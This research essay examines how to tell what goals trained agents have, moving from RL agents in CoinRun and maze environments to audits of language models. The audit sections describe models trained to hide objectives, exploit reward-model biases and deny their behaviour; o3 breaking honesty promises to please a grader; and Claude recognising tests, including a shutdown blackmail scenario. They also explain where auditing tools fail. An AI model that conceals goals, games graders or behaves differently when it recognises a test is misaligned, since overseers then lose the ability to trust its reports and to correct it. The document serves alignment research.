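### Whether these agents have goals

Some people would deny that a CoinRun agent has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues offer a test, based on earlier work by Orseau and colleagues, that compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. On one, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward R. On the other, it comes from a device, which follows a rule d without pursuing anything:

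p(τ | agent) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p(τ | device) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each reward or rule, and the sums run over all the candidates. The path counts as goal-directed if the first number is larger. In a small grid world, the probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 when it led to the goal's former location. It was 0.07 when the path came from a system that had memorised one route and then started somewhere else.

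The result depends on which rewards and rules the researchers include, and "keep moving right" could plausibly be included as either. CoinRun agents get past many different obstacles to reach the same place, which looks like more than a reflex. But when Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it each of the 114 times it got there, which looks more like a preference for a direction than for a destination.

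There is a similar dispute about language models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that language models have robust internal representations, but that desires also require stable dispositions to act. The way the models play games suggests they have such dispositions, though the evidence is inconclusive. The paper also mentions that there may be no determinate fact about how our ordinary concepts apply to them.

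Behaviour alone may not settle the question. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can miss its target while acting sensibly on false beliefs about where things are. It decoded a map of a grid world from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, and checked whether the model's moves made sense given that map. This is a good way to distinguish a mistaken belief from the lack of a goal, but the researchers had told the model where to go, whereas in CoinRun we don't know the target.

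For this question, a goal can be whatever leads a system to the same outcome by different means. Someone who rejects even this weak sense of "goal" can still ask whether the agent's destination was already settled before the coin moved.

### Dispositions in untried situations

One answer is that the goal's content was settled by what the agent would have done if the coin had been elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues kept the weights fixed during the test, so the test can't have changed the agent. On this answer, its behaviour revealed a goal it already had, which was never the coin.

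This answer runs into a version of the disjunction problem, because agents are also disposed to fail. An agent that would fall into lava at a certain jump isn't trying to reach the lava. Comparing the agent's whole paths with candidate goals helps, because one fall is unlikely to make "reach the lava" the best explanation of everything else the agent does.

An agent's dispositions can also be too untidy for any simple description. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere, in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner divided. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes and went towards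 the corner in many of the others.

Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to the cheese, so the network seems more likely to go to the cheese when it appears nearby. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. Its dispositions also fit a single goal, "the cheese if it's close and otherwise the corner".

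### The internal mechanism

Another answer is that a mechanism inside the network settled the content. If the network has a state that tracks the cheese and guides its movements, perhaps its goal was the cheese even when the cheese was always in the corner.

Mini and colleagues found such a state. At one layer, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In eleven of these channels, the activations were high where the cheese was. They replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

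They also steered the network without using another maze, by setting one activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value. The network then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. But they couldn't send it everywhere, and moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all eleven channels, so the network must also track cheese in other ways.

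This is strong evidence that the channels carry the cheese's location, but weaker evidence that they carry a goal. If someone changed your belief about where the bakery was, you would walk to a different street but still want bread. The edits might likewise change the network's representation of where the cheese is without changing its goal. In the paper, subtracting the vector for the presence of cheese often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving the cheese, which supports this interpretation.

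A mechanism can also contain more than one candidate for the agent's goal. CoinRun agents learn with an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the agent passed through the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the actor kept moving right. The critic's estimates therefore suggest a goal of reaching the wall, while the actor's moves suggest a goal of moving right. The actor is the better guide to the agent's goal because it alone chooses the moves, but that reason is based on behaviour.

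On this answer too, the shift reveals something that was already there, though the researchers could recognise a cheese-tracking channel only by moving the cheese.

### What training selected

Perhaps the goal is whatever training selected the agent's behaviour for. Training in CoinRun reinforced moving right because it led to the coin, the only source of reward. On this view, the goal was the coin all along, and running past it after conditions change is a mistake in how the agent pursues that goal.

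But the two developers who rewarded different things ended up with identical networks. This answer would give those networks different goals, just as theories of function can assign different functions to identical things with different histories. A goal assigned this way would be a poor guide to what the agent will do.

A comparison with evolution, which Langosco and colleagues mention, also counts against this answer. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but people mostly care about things like food and love. Someone who chooses to have no children isn't making a mistake about their own goals. What selection favoured can explain why a creature has a goal without being what the goal is about.

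Saul Kripke raised a more general problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant "quus", where

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If so, she should have answered 5. All her previous answers fit both rules. The sceptic claims that nothing in her past, including what went on in her mind, determined which rule she was following. This is a stronger claim than that we can't tell which rule it was.

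The training episodes are like her earlier sums. They fit "reach the coin", "reach the right end" and even "reach the coin until next March, then stand still". A defender of selection can reply that the coin caused the rewards and the right end did not, since the program would have rewarded reaching a coin anywhere. This reply separates the first two goals, but it relies on what the reward program would have done in situations that never arose, so the episodes alone don't settle the content.

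Millikan replied to Kripke that evolution can give a mechanism a purpose that covers cases that have never come up. Training might do the same, but the resulting purpose could be as indeterminate as the purpose of the state that makes frogs snap at flies, because two different goals can each describe every success.

### Indeterminate until something settles it

The remaining answer is that there was no fact about which goal the agent had before the coin moved. The philosopher Mark Wilson gave an example of how a later event could settle such a question. An isolated community has a word for birds and has never seen an aeroplane. If its members first see one flying overhead, they call it a bird. If they first find it wrecked in the jungle with its crew camping inside, they call it a house. Either way, they think they are using their words as they always have.

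This isn't a good model of a network with fixed weights and no memory between episodes. Researchers can give copies of the network the same situations in different orders, and every copy will respond to a given situation in the same way. Encountering the first moved coin therefore doesn't affect how the network will respond to the second.

Kripke's argument doesn't support the idea that an event settles the goal's content either, because the sceptic can make the same argument after the event. An agent that has run past one coin might be heading for the right end, for the wall, or simply to the right. The test with a permeable wall counted against the wall, but further tests would still leave other possibilities open.

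Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that there is no such fact and explains our talk of meaning without one. We say that the woman means addition as long as her answers generally agree with ours. Similarly, until the agent runs past a coin, developers could say that its goal is to reach the coin. The shift would then remove their grounds for that description without revealing a hidden goal or creating a new one. If the argument works, though, it applies equally to the developers' intention that the agent should reach the coin, so it gives no special reason to think that trained goals are less definite than human ones.

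A later event can create a goal if the system is still learning. The replication of CoinRun also tested an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards. This agent went back for the coin where the standard agent got stuck. If its earlier training had left both goals open, the new levels may have helped decide between them.

Language models provide better evidence. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to assign crews to trading voyages in a fictional world. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of rules for sharing out work that never mentions price, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples of the task in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice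 of crew. In some versions, they replaced 164 of these examples (2%) with ones in which the two conflicted and the answer went against the documents the model had been trained on. The table shows how GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, assigned crews in new cases where the two conflicted.

| What the model had read about | Conflicting examples | Choices that fit what it had read |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | None | 90% |
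| Charter | 2%, favouring profit | 13% |
| Profit | None | 92% |
| Profit | 2%, favouring the charter | 46% |

The ambiguous examples were the same for both kinds of model, so the earlier documents must explain why the models behaved differently. The documents' effect also depended on the training method. In a smaller model, documents about the charter raised charter-following choices by 34% when the model learned from ambiguous examples, but by only 8% when it learned by reinforcement on the ambiguous task.

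The 164 examples seem to have created a new motive rather than revealed an old one, because a model with the same earlier training but no conflicting examples kept to the charter. The change may have been more like a new trade-off than a complete switch. The model trained on the conflicting examples followed the charter less often as the charter's crew became more expensive, while price had little effect on the model trained without them. Most of the results come from one training run per condition, so the exact percentages could easily change.

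For a network with fixed weights, the answers based on dispositions and mechanism seem largely right. The weights already determined where the agent would go before anyone moved the coin, even if neither "reach the coin" nor "reach the right end" describes that behavior well. For a model that is still learning, the answer can change, possibly after only a small amount of new training.

### Why a report can inherit the ambiguity

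Asking the two charter-trained models about their motives would have revealed little difference between them. They knew the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. Yet one followed the charter in 90% of conflicts and the other in 13%. Their reports presumably came from the documents they had read, and the later examples did little to change those reports.

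Training a system to report its goal doesn't solve the problem if the training uses the same ambiguous episodes. Suppose developers give a CoinRun agent a way to answer the question "What are you trying to reach?" and reward the answer "the coin". The agent could learn to name whatever it is heading for, or to say "the coin" whenever someone asks, and either would earn the same reward. Even if the answer depended on the agent's internal goal, the agent would have learned the word only in episodes where the coin is at the right end of the level, so "coin" might mean either the coin or the right end. A language model has learned the public meaning of "coin" from other texts, which helps with the ambiguity of the word, but its answer might still not depend on its goal.

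Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about honesty. In their example, developers train a system to report whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's judgements, all of which happen to be right. The system could learn to report what it believes about the code or to predict the engineer's judgement. These give different answers only when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training method does not favour some equally capable systems over others, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer, even though the feedback was perfect.

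The theorem shows only that this may happen. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, though nobody can yet say reliably which. The proof also assumes that questions refer unambiguously to something in the world, so it doesn't address the doubt about what "coin" means. A model's report could still add information if the model had learned to give such reports in other situations where developers knew which goal was active.

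### Tests before deployment

The most direct test is to create situations in which the candidate goals require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these distinguishing levels. The test also has to check the agent's capability, because a low score could mean that the agent has the wrong goal or that it can't handle the new level.

The paper's version of a game called Keys and Chests shows how to do this. Agents earn rewards only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues had trained agents where keys were scarce and found that the agents went out of their way to collect every key when keys were plentiful. In the 2025 paper's distinguishing levels, an agent can reach at most three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests it gives keys too much priority. The researchers therefore counted keys as well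 as chests.

Developers can use distinguishing levels to test an agent or to train it, but training on them may change the goal they were meant to detect. Developers should therefore keep some levels only for testing, and run the tests on a copy of the agent with fixed weights. Researchers can also swap activations between situations, as Mini and colleagues did, to see which property of the target guides the agent.

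These tests can distinguish only between goals that someone has thought of. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which they placed at random so that the agent couldn't learn to seek a fixed location instead. When they offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Tests that varied only the line's position would not have revealed this.

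Some candidate goals are hard to tell apart by rearranging the environment. Developers train language models with a grader, an automated process that scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that does what its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to tell the two apart by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

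They then gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. With a late version of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The later version's honesty apparently depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward.

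This test also changes the model's weights, so it could create the behaviour it is supposed to detect. To reduce that risk, the researchers wrote documents about what the grader and the leadership preferred, without describing how models responded. They also tried the test on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. In short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. This suggests that the test mostly reveals existing tendencies, at least in tasks like these.

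Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but the model may then recognise the test. In one example the researchers picked out, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader and the users as a test and submitted the code the users preferred.

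## Checking a model's stated goals against its internal states

Suppose a model says that its goal is to help its users. To check this, a developer has to find an internal state that fits the description and show that it guides what the model does. Finding the state isn't enough by itself, because a model that aimed only to look helpful would also need a state about helping users. The developer also needs some reason to expect the state to keep guiding the model in untested situations, since many different goals would produce good behaviour in familiar ones.

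Most experiments cover only part of this check. In some, researchers train a model to behave in a certain way and see whether it can describe the behaviour. In others, they train a model to hide an objective and see whether an investigator can find it.

### Describing a learned tendency

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. The training examples showed these choices without describing them. When the researchers later asked the models about their attitude to risk, without showing them the examples, the models still tended to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

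Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated this experiment and two others on open-weight models. One model learned to write insecure code. Others learned to play a game in which they had to get the user to say a secret word without saying it themselves or revealing their aim. The researchers then asked the models questions such as "Which word do you want the user to say?"

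The researchers trained only a tiny adapter in one layer of each model. They also tried replacing the adapter with a single trained vector added to the model's activations. The table shows how often the models' answers correctly described the behaviour.

| What the model learned to do | With the adapter | With one vector |
|---|---|---|
| Make risky choices | 100% | 100% |
| Write insecure code | 85% | 87% |
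| Get the user to say "ring" | 66% | 66% |
| Get the user to say "spring" | 56% | 61% |

A single vector may succeed because the same vector that makes a model favour risk when it chooses between lotteries also makes it favour the word "risk" when it describes itself. The report would then be accurate even though the model hadn't examined anything. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that training a model to take risks may also train it to call itself risk-seeking. But the vectors didn't just make the models admit to bad habits in general. When Bozoukov and colleagues used the vector for one behaviour and asked about the other, only 10% to 22% of answers were correct.

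Such reports can also become outdated. Baines and colleagues trained models on a fictional charter, and the models kept reporting a preference for following rules even after a few conflicting examples had largely stopped them from following rules.

Plunkett and colleagues tested more detailed reports, with much the same design as the experiment on Gregor Samsa's washing machines. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. For condos, the five randomly weighted attributes included floor area and ceiling height. If the weights, each between −100 and 100, are w₁ to w₅ and an option's values are a₁ to a₅, the character chose the option with the higher

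score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

The models were trained on 50 choices for each character but were never shown the weights. The researchers estimated the weights each model was using from new choices it made, then compared them with the weights it reported. The two correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this training, the same models' answers correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the result.

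The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 55% of the variation in its weights after training, up from about 29%.

This second round of training counted the intended weights as correct, rather than the ones the model had learned. The two were close here, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. But a developer who used the same method to train a model to report its goal would be rewarding it for stating the intended goal, even if it had learned a different one.

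Another limit Singh and colleagues mention is that the reports may draw on stored self-knowledge rather than on monitoring during the choice. The models also weren't trained to hide their preferences, so we can infer little from these experiments about a model that conceals its goal.

### Finding a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, which score another model's answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same model, describe the training. The model first learned from fabricated documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor, were not. Further training taught the model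 to act on 47 of the biases without revealing why.

The five remaining biases help test whether the objective extends to new situations. A model would be expected to act on them if its objective were a high score from the reward model, but not if it had only learned 47 separate habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its objective. Bricken and colleagues then replaced the teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the fabricated documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that such an autoencoder may be mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

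In their own audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent different combinations of tools. A run succeeded if the agent showed that the model knew its odd behaviours were documented biases of reward models.

Questioning the model revealed odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, but rarely their cause. Training data helped much more when agents searched the right part of it. Agents that could search only the early training text often searched for "reward model" and found the fabricated study almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there. The sparse autoencoder, this time trained on generic text, helped agents find individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias.

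Natural language autoencoders helped when agents had no training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that agents with this tool found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% without it. In a typical success, the agent got the model to behave oddly and then read descriptions of its activations, some of which called the behaviour a known reward-model bias. The tool mainly helped agents connect odd behaviours to their cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

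An auditor would probably find this harder with an ordinary model. The researchers read a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Natural language autoencoders they trained on a later layer produced descriptions that mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone who didn't know what was hidden in the model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

The verbalizer also began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained information about the fabricated study. It might have supplied the link between chocolate and reward models itself. The failure at the later layer is some evidence against this, since a verbalizer trained there would have started with the same information. A better control would give the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing a chocolate recipe. If the descriptions still mentioned reward-model bias, the idea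 would be coming from the verbalizer.

The standard for success also doesn't distinguish knowing about a bias from aiming to exploit it. A model that had only read the documents might also have a state about reward-model bias when it discussed chocolate. The researchers knew what they had trained this model to do, but in an ordinary audit they would still need to show that the state affected the model's choices, perhaps by suppressing it and checking whether the model stopped adding chocolate to recipes.

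### Models that learned to deny their behaviour

Testing a single model can't show which auditing methods work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some versions subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They trained half the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on example conversations.

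Many of the models readily confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method used answers with the confession edited out. A second method also penalised the original confessions and worked better. Confessions became much rarer, but the models behaved as before. A denial from such a model is therefore very weak evidence that it doesn't have the behaviour.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This is generous, because an auditor of a real model would still have to work out which guess to believe.

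| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many plain-text passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many messages the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, another model generated varied prompts and passed the target's responses to the agent. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than conversation. Having the target continue plain text or write the user's messages may work partly because it learned to hide its behaviour when answering as an assistant. One target, for example, wrote messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to test whether the target treated such users differently.

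Five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But supplying the opening words of many answers led to success in 15 of 16 runs. The interpretability tools slightly lowered the average on models with the stronger training against confession.

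Steering towards honesty did worst because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time on them. The agents also misinterpreted good evidence. One set of summaries correctly described a model becoming more enthusiastic over a conversation, but the agents took this for sycophancy.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model might behave well in an audit only because it recognises the audit. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but a verbalizer's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

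To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing the model's awareness of a test if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic reports a rate of 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never said it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users. It was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

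These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description independently had a 0.35% chance of mentioning an evaluation, the rate for 50 tokens would be

1 − (1 − 0.0035)⁵⁰ ≈ 16%

With 25 tokens, the measure would give a rate of about 8% for the same model, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons. In the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate than the model's own statements did, apparently because the sample often missed the short passage where the model mentioned its suspicion.

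The researchers can't observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so they varied conditions that should affect that belief. The measured rate was higher in evaluations than in ordinary use. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of evaluation and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic, such as by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual message from someone working in a lab.

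Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows only that some state tracks the difference between evaluations and ordinary use. A state that represented artificial prompts or the format of benchmarks would change in the same way. This objection seems right, because people can recognise an exam question in a textbook without believing they are sitting an exam. Some of the descriptions counted as awareness mentioned only that a task looked like SWE-bench. In a sample of 50 ordinary coding conversations, the measure flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

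Researchers could find out whether an internal state is a belief about being tested or only a response to exam-like text by using prompts whose format conflicts with the evidence about their purpose. They could give the model an exam-style question from a student who is clearly revising, and a casual message after convincing evidence that the conversation is a test. A belief about being tested should appear only with the casual message, and a state about exam-like text only with the student's question. Researchers would also need to show that the state affects the model's decisions. An auditor might care more about this effect, because a state that improves the model's conduct during tests makes the tests misleading whether or not it counts as a belief.

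### False claims and longer training

A verbalizer can also make false claims, and further training doesn't necessarily make it more useful for audits. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) studied both problems with Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*.

There is good evidence that descriptions of a model's activations can reveal information the model doesn't readily report. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen identified a writer's native language, age group or historical period more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. In another test, researchers gave Qwen a broken lookup tool and kept the cases where it invented a result without saying so. Some descriptions from those cases used phrases such as "mock license records". The method that flagged these descriptions flagged only about 1% of descriptions from cases where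 Qwen hadn't invented a result.

To reduce false claims, the researchers added a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training instead, the descriptions contained fewer false claims mainly because they became vague. The reward didn't cover claims that the text couldn't confirm or refute, including claims about the model's inner state, so the verbalizer wouldn't have been penalised for a false statement about a goal.

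Every score improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became worse at identifying a text's historical period and at mentioning a plausible method for solving a maths problem, even though they kept getting better at reconstructing activations. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may have replaced information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction.

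Another test was to identify whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer. The researchers determined the truth by removing the hint and checking whether the answer changed. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing cite *Would this change your answer?*, which found that several methods of reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. This matters for checking goals because a claim about a model's goal is partly a claim about what it would do in a different situation.

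### When two methods find nothing

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. An auditor uses two methods, perhaps questioning and a verbalizer. Each method flags a hidden goal 80% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. These numbers are invented.

If the methods make errors independently and neither finds anything, the probability of a hidden goal is

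(0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.004 / 0.733 ≈ 0.5%

If the second method merely copies the first, its result adds nothing, and the probability is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 2.4%

That is more than four times as high, although the auditor sees the same two results.

| Result | Probability of a hidden goal, independent errors | Probability, one method copies the other |
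|---|---|---|
| Neither flags a goal | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Only one flags a goal | 16.5% | Cannot happen |
| Both flag a goal | 87.7% | 47.1% |

Real methods will usually fall between these extremes. For example, a verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model may have learned the same standard description of the model's goals, but it also receives an activation.

The assumption that each method finds 80% of hidden goals is also optimistic. Suppose a method finds only 15%, the upper figure for agents with natural language autoencoders and no training data. Even if the method never raised a false alarm, an audit that found nothing would lower the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to only about 8.6%. Repeating the audit would help if the failures were due to chance, but not if the agent read the wrong layer every time.

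### What to test next

Suppose again that the model says its goal is to help its users, and that the internal evidence supports this. The auditor should check whether the report and the evidence share a source of error, for instance by using a verbalizer that didn't start as a copy of the model. The auditor should then create new situations in which helping the user and pleasing the grader require different answers. If the model helps the user, the auditor can suppress the internal state thought to represent the goal of helping and repeat the test. If the model still helps just as often, either that state wasn't guiding it or the network has another route to the same behaviour.

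The internal evidence might instead suggest that the model is trying to please the grader. The label could be wrong, or the model could be representing graders without trying to please them. The auditor can strengthen and weaken the labeled state in situations where the user and the grader want different things. If the model does what the grader wants more often when the state is stronger and less often when it is weaker, that supports the label and counts against the model's report. Taking the same reading from a similar model with no training to please graders would also help. If the reading were just as strong there, it would be weak evidence about this model's goal.

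Sometimes a model confesses to a hidden goal that the internal evidence doesn't show. The confession might be false, like many of those produced by steering towards honesty, or the tools might have missed the relevant state. The auditor can work out what the confessed goal would lead the model to do and test for that behaviour without mentioning the confession. If the model behaves as predicted, it makes sense to search other layers and the training data for evidence of the goal. If it repeatedly doesn't, despite having the opportunity and the ability, the confession is probably false.

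If the model reports a hidden goal and the internal evidence points to the same one, the auditor still needs to check that the model acts on it. Reporting the goal may have activated the internal state, so the auditor should look for that state in conversations where nobody has asked about goals. Training data can show where the goal might have come from and which behaviours training did not directly reward. In the model that Marks and colleagues trained, those behaviours would be the five biases that its earlier training data described but its later training left out.
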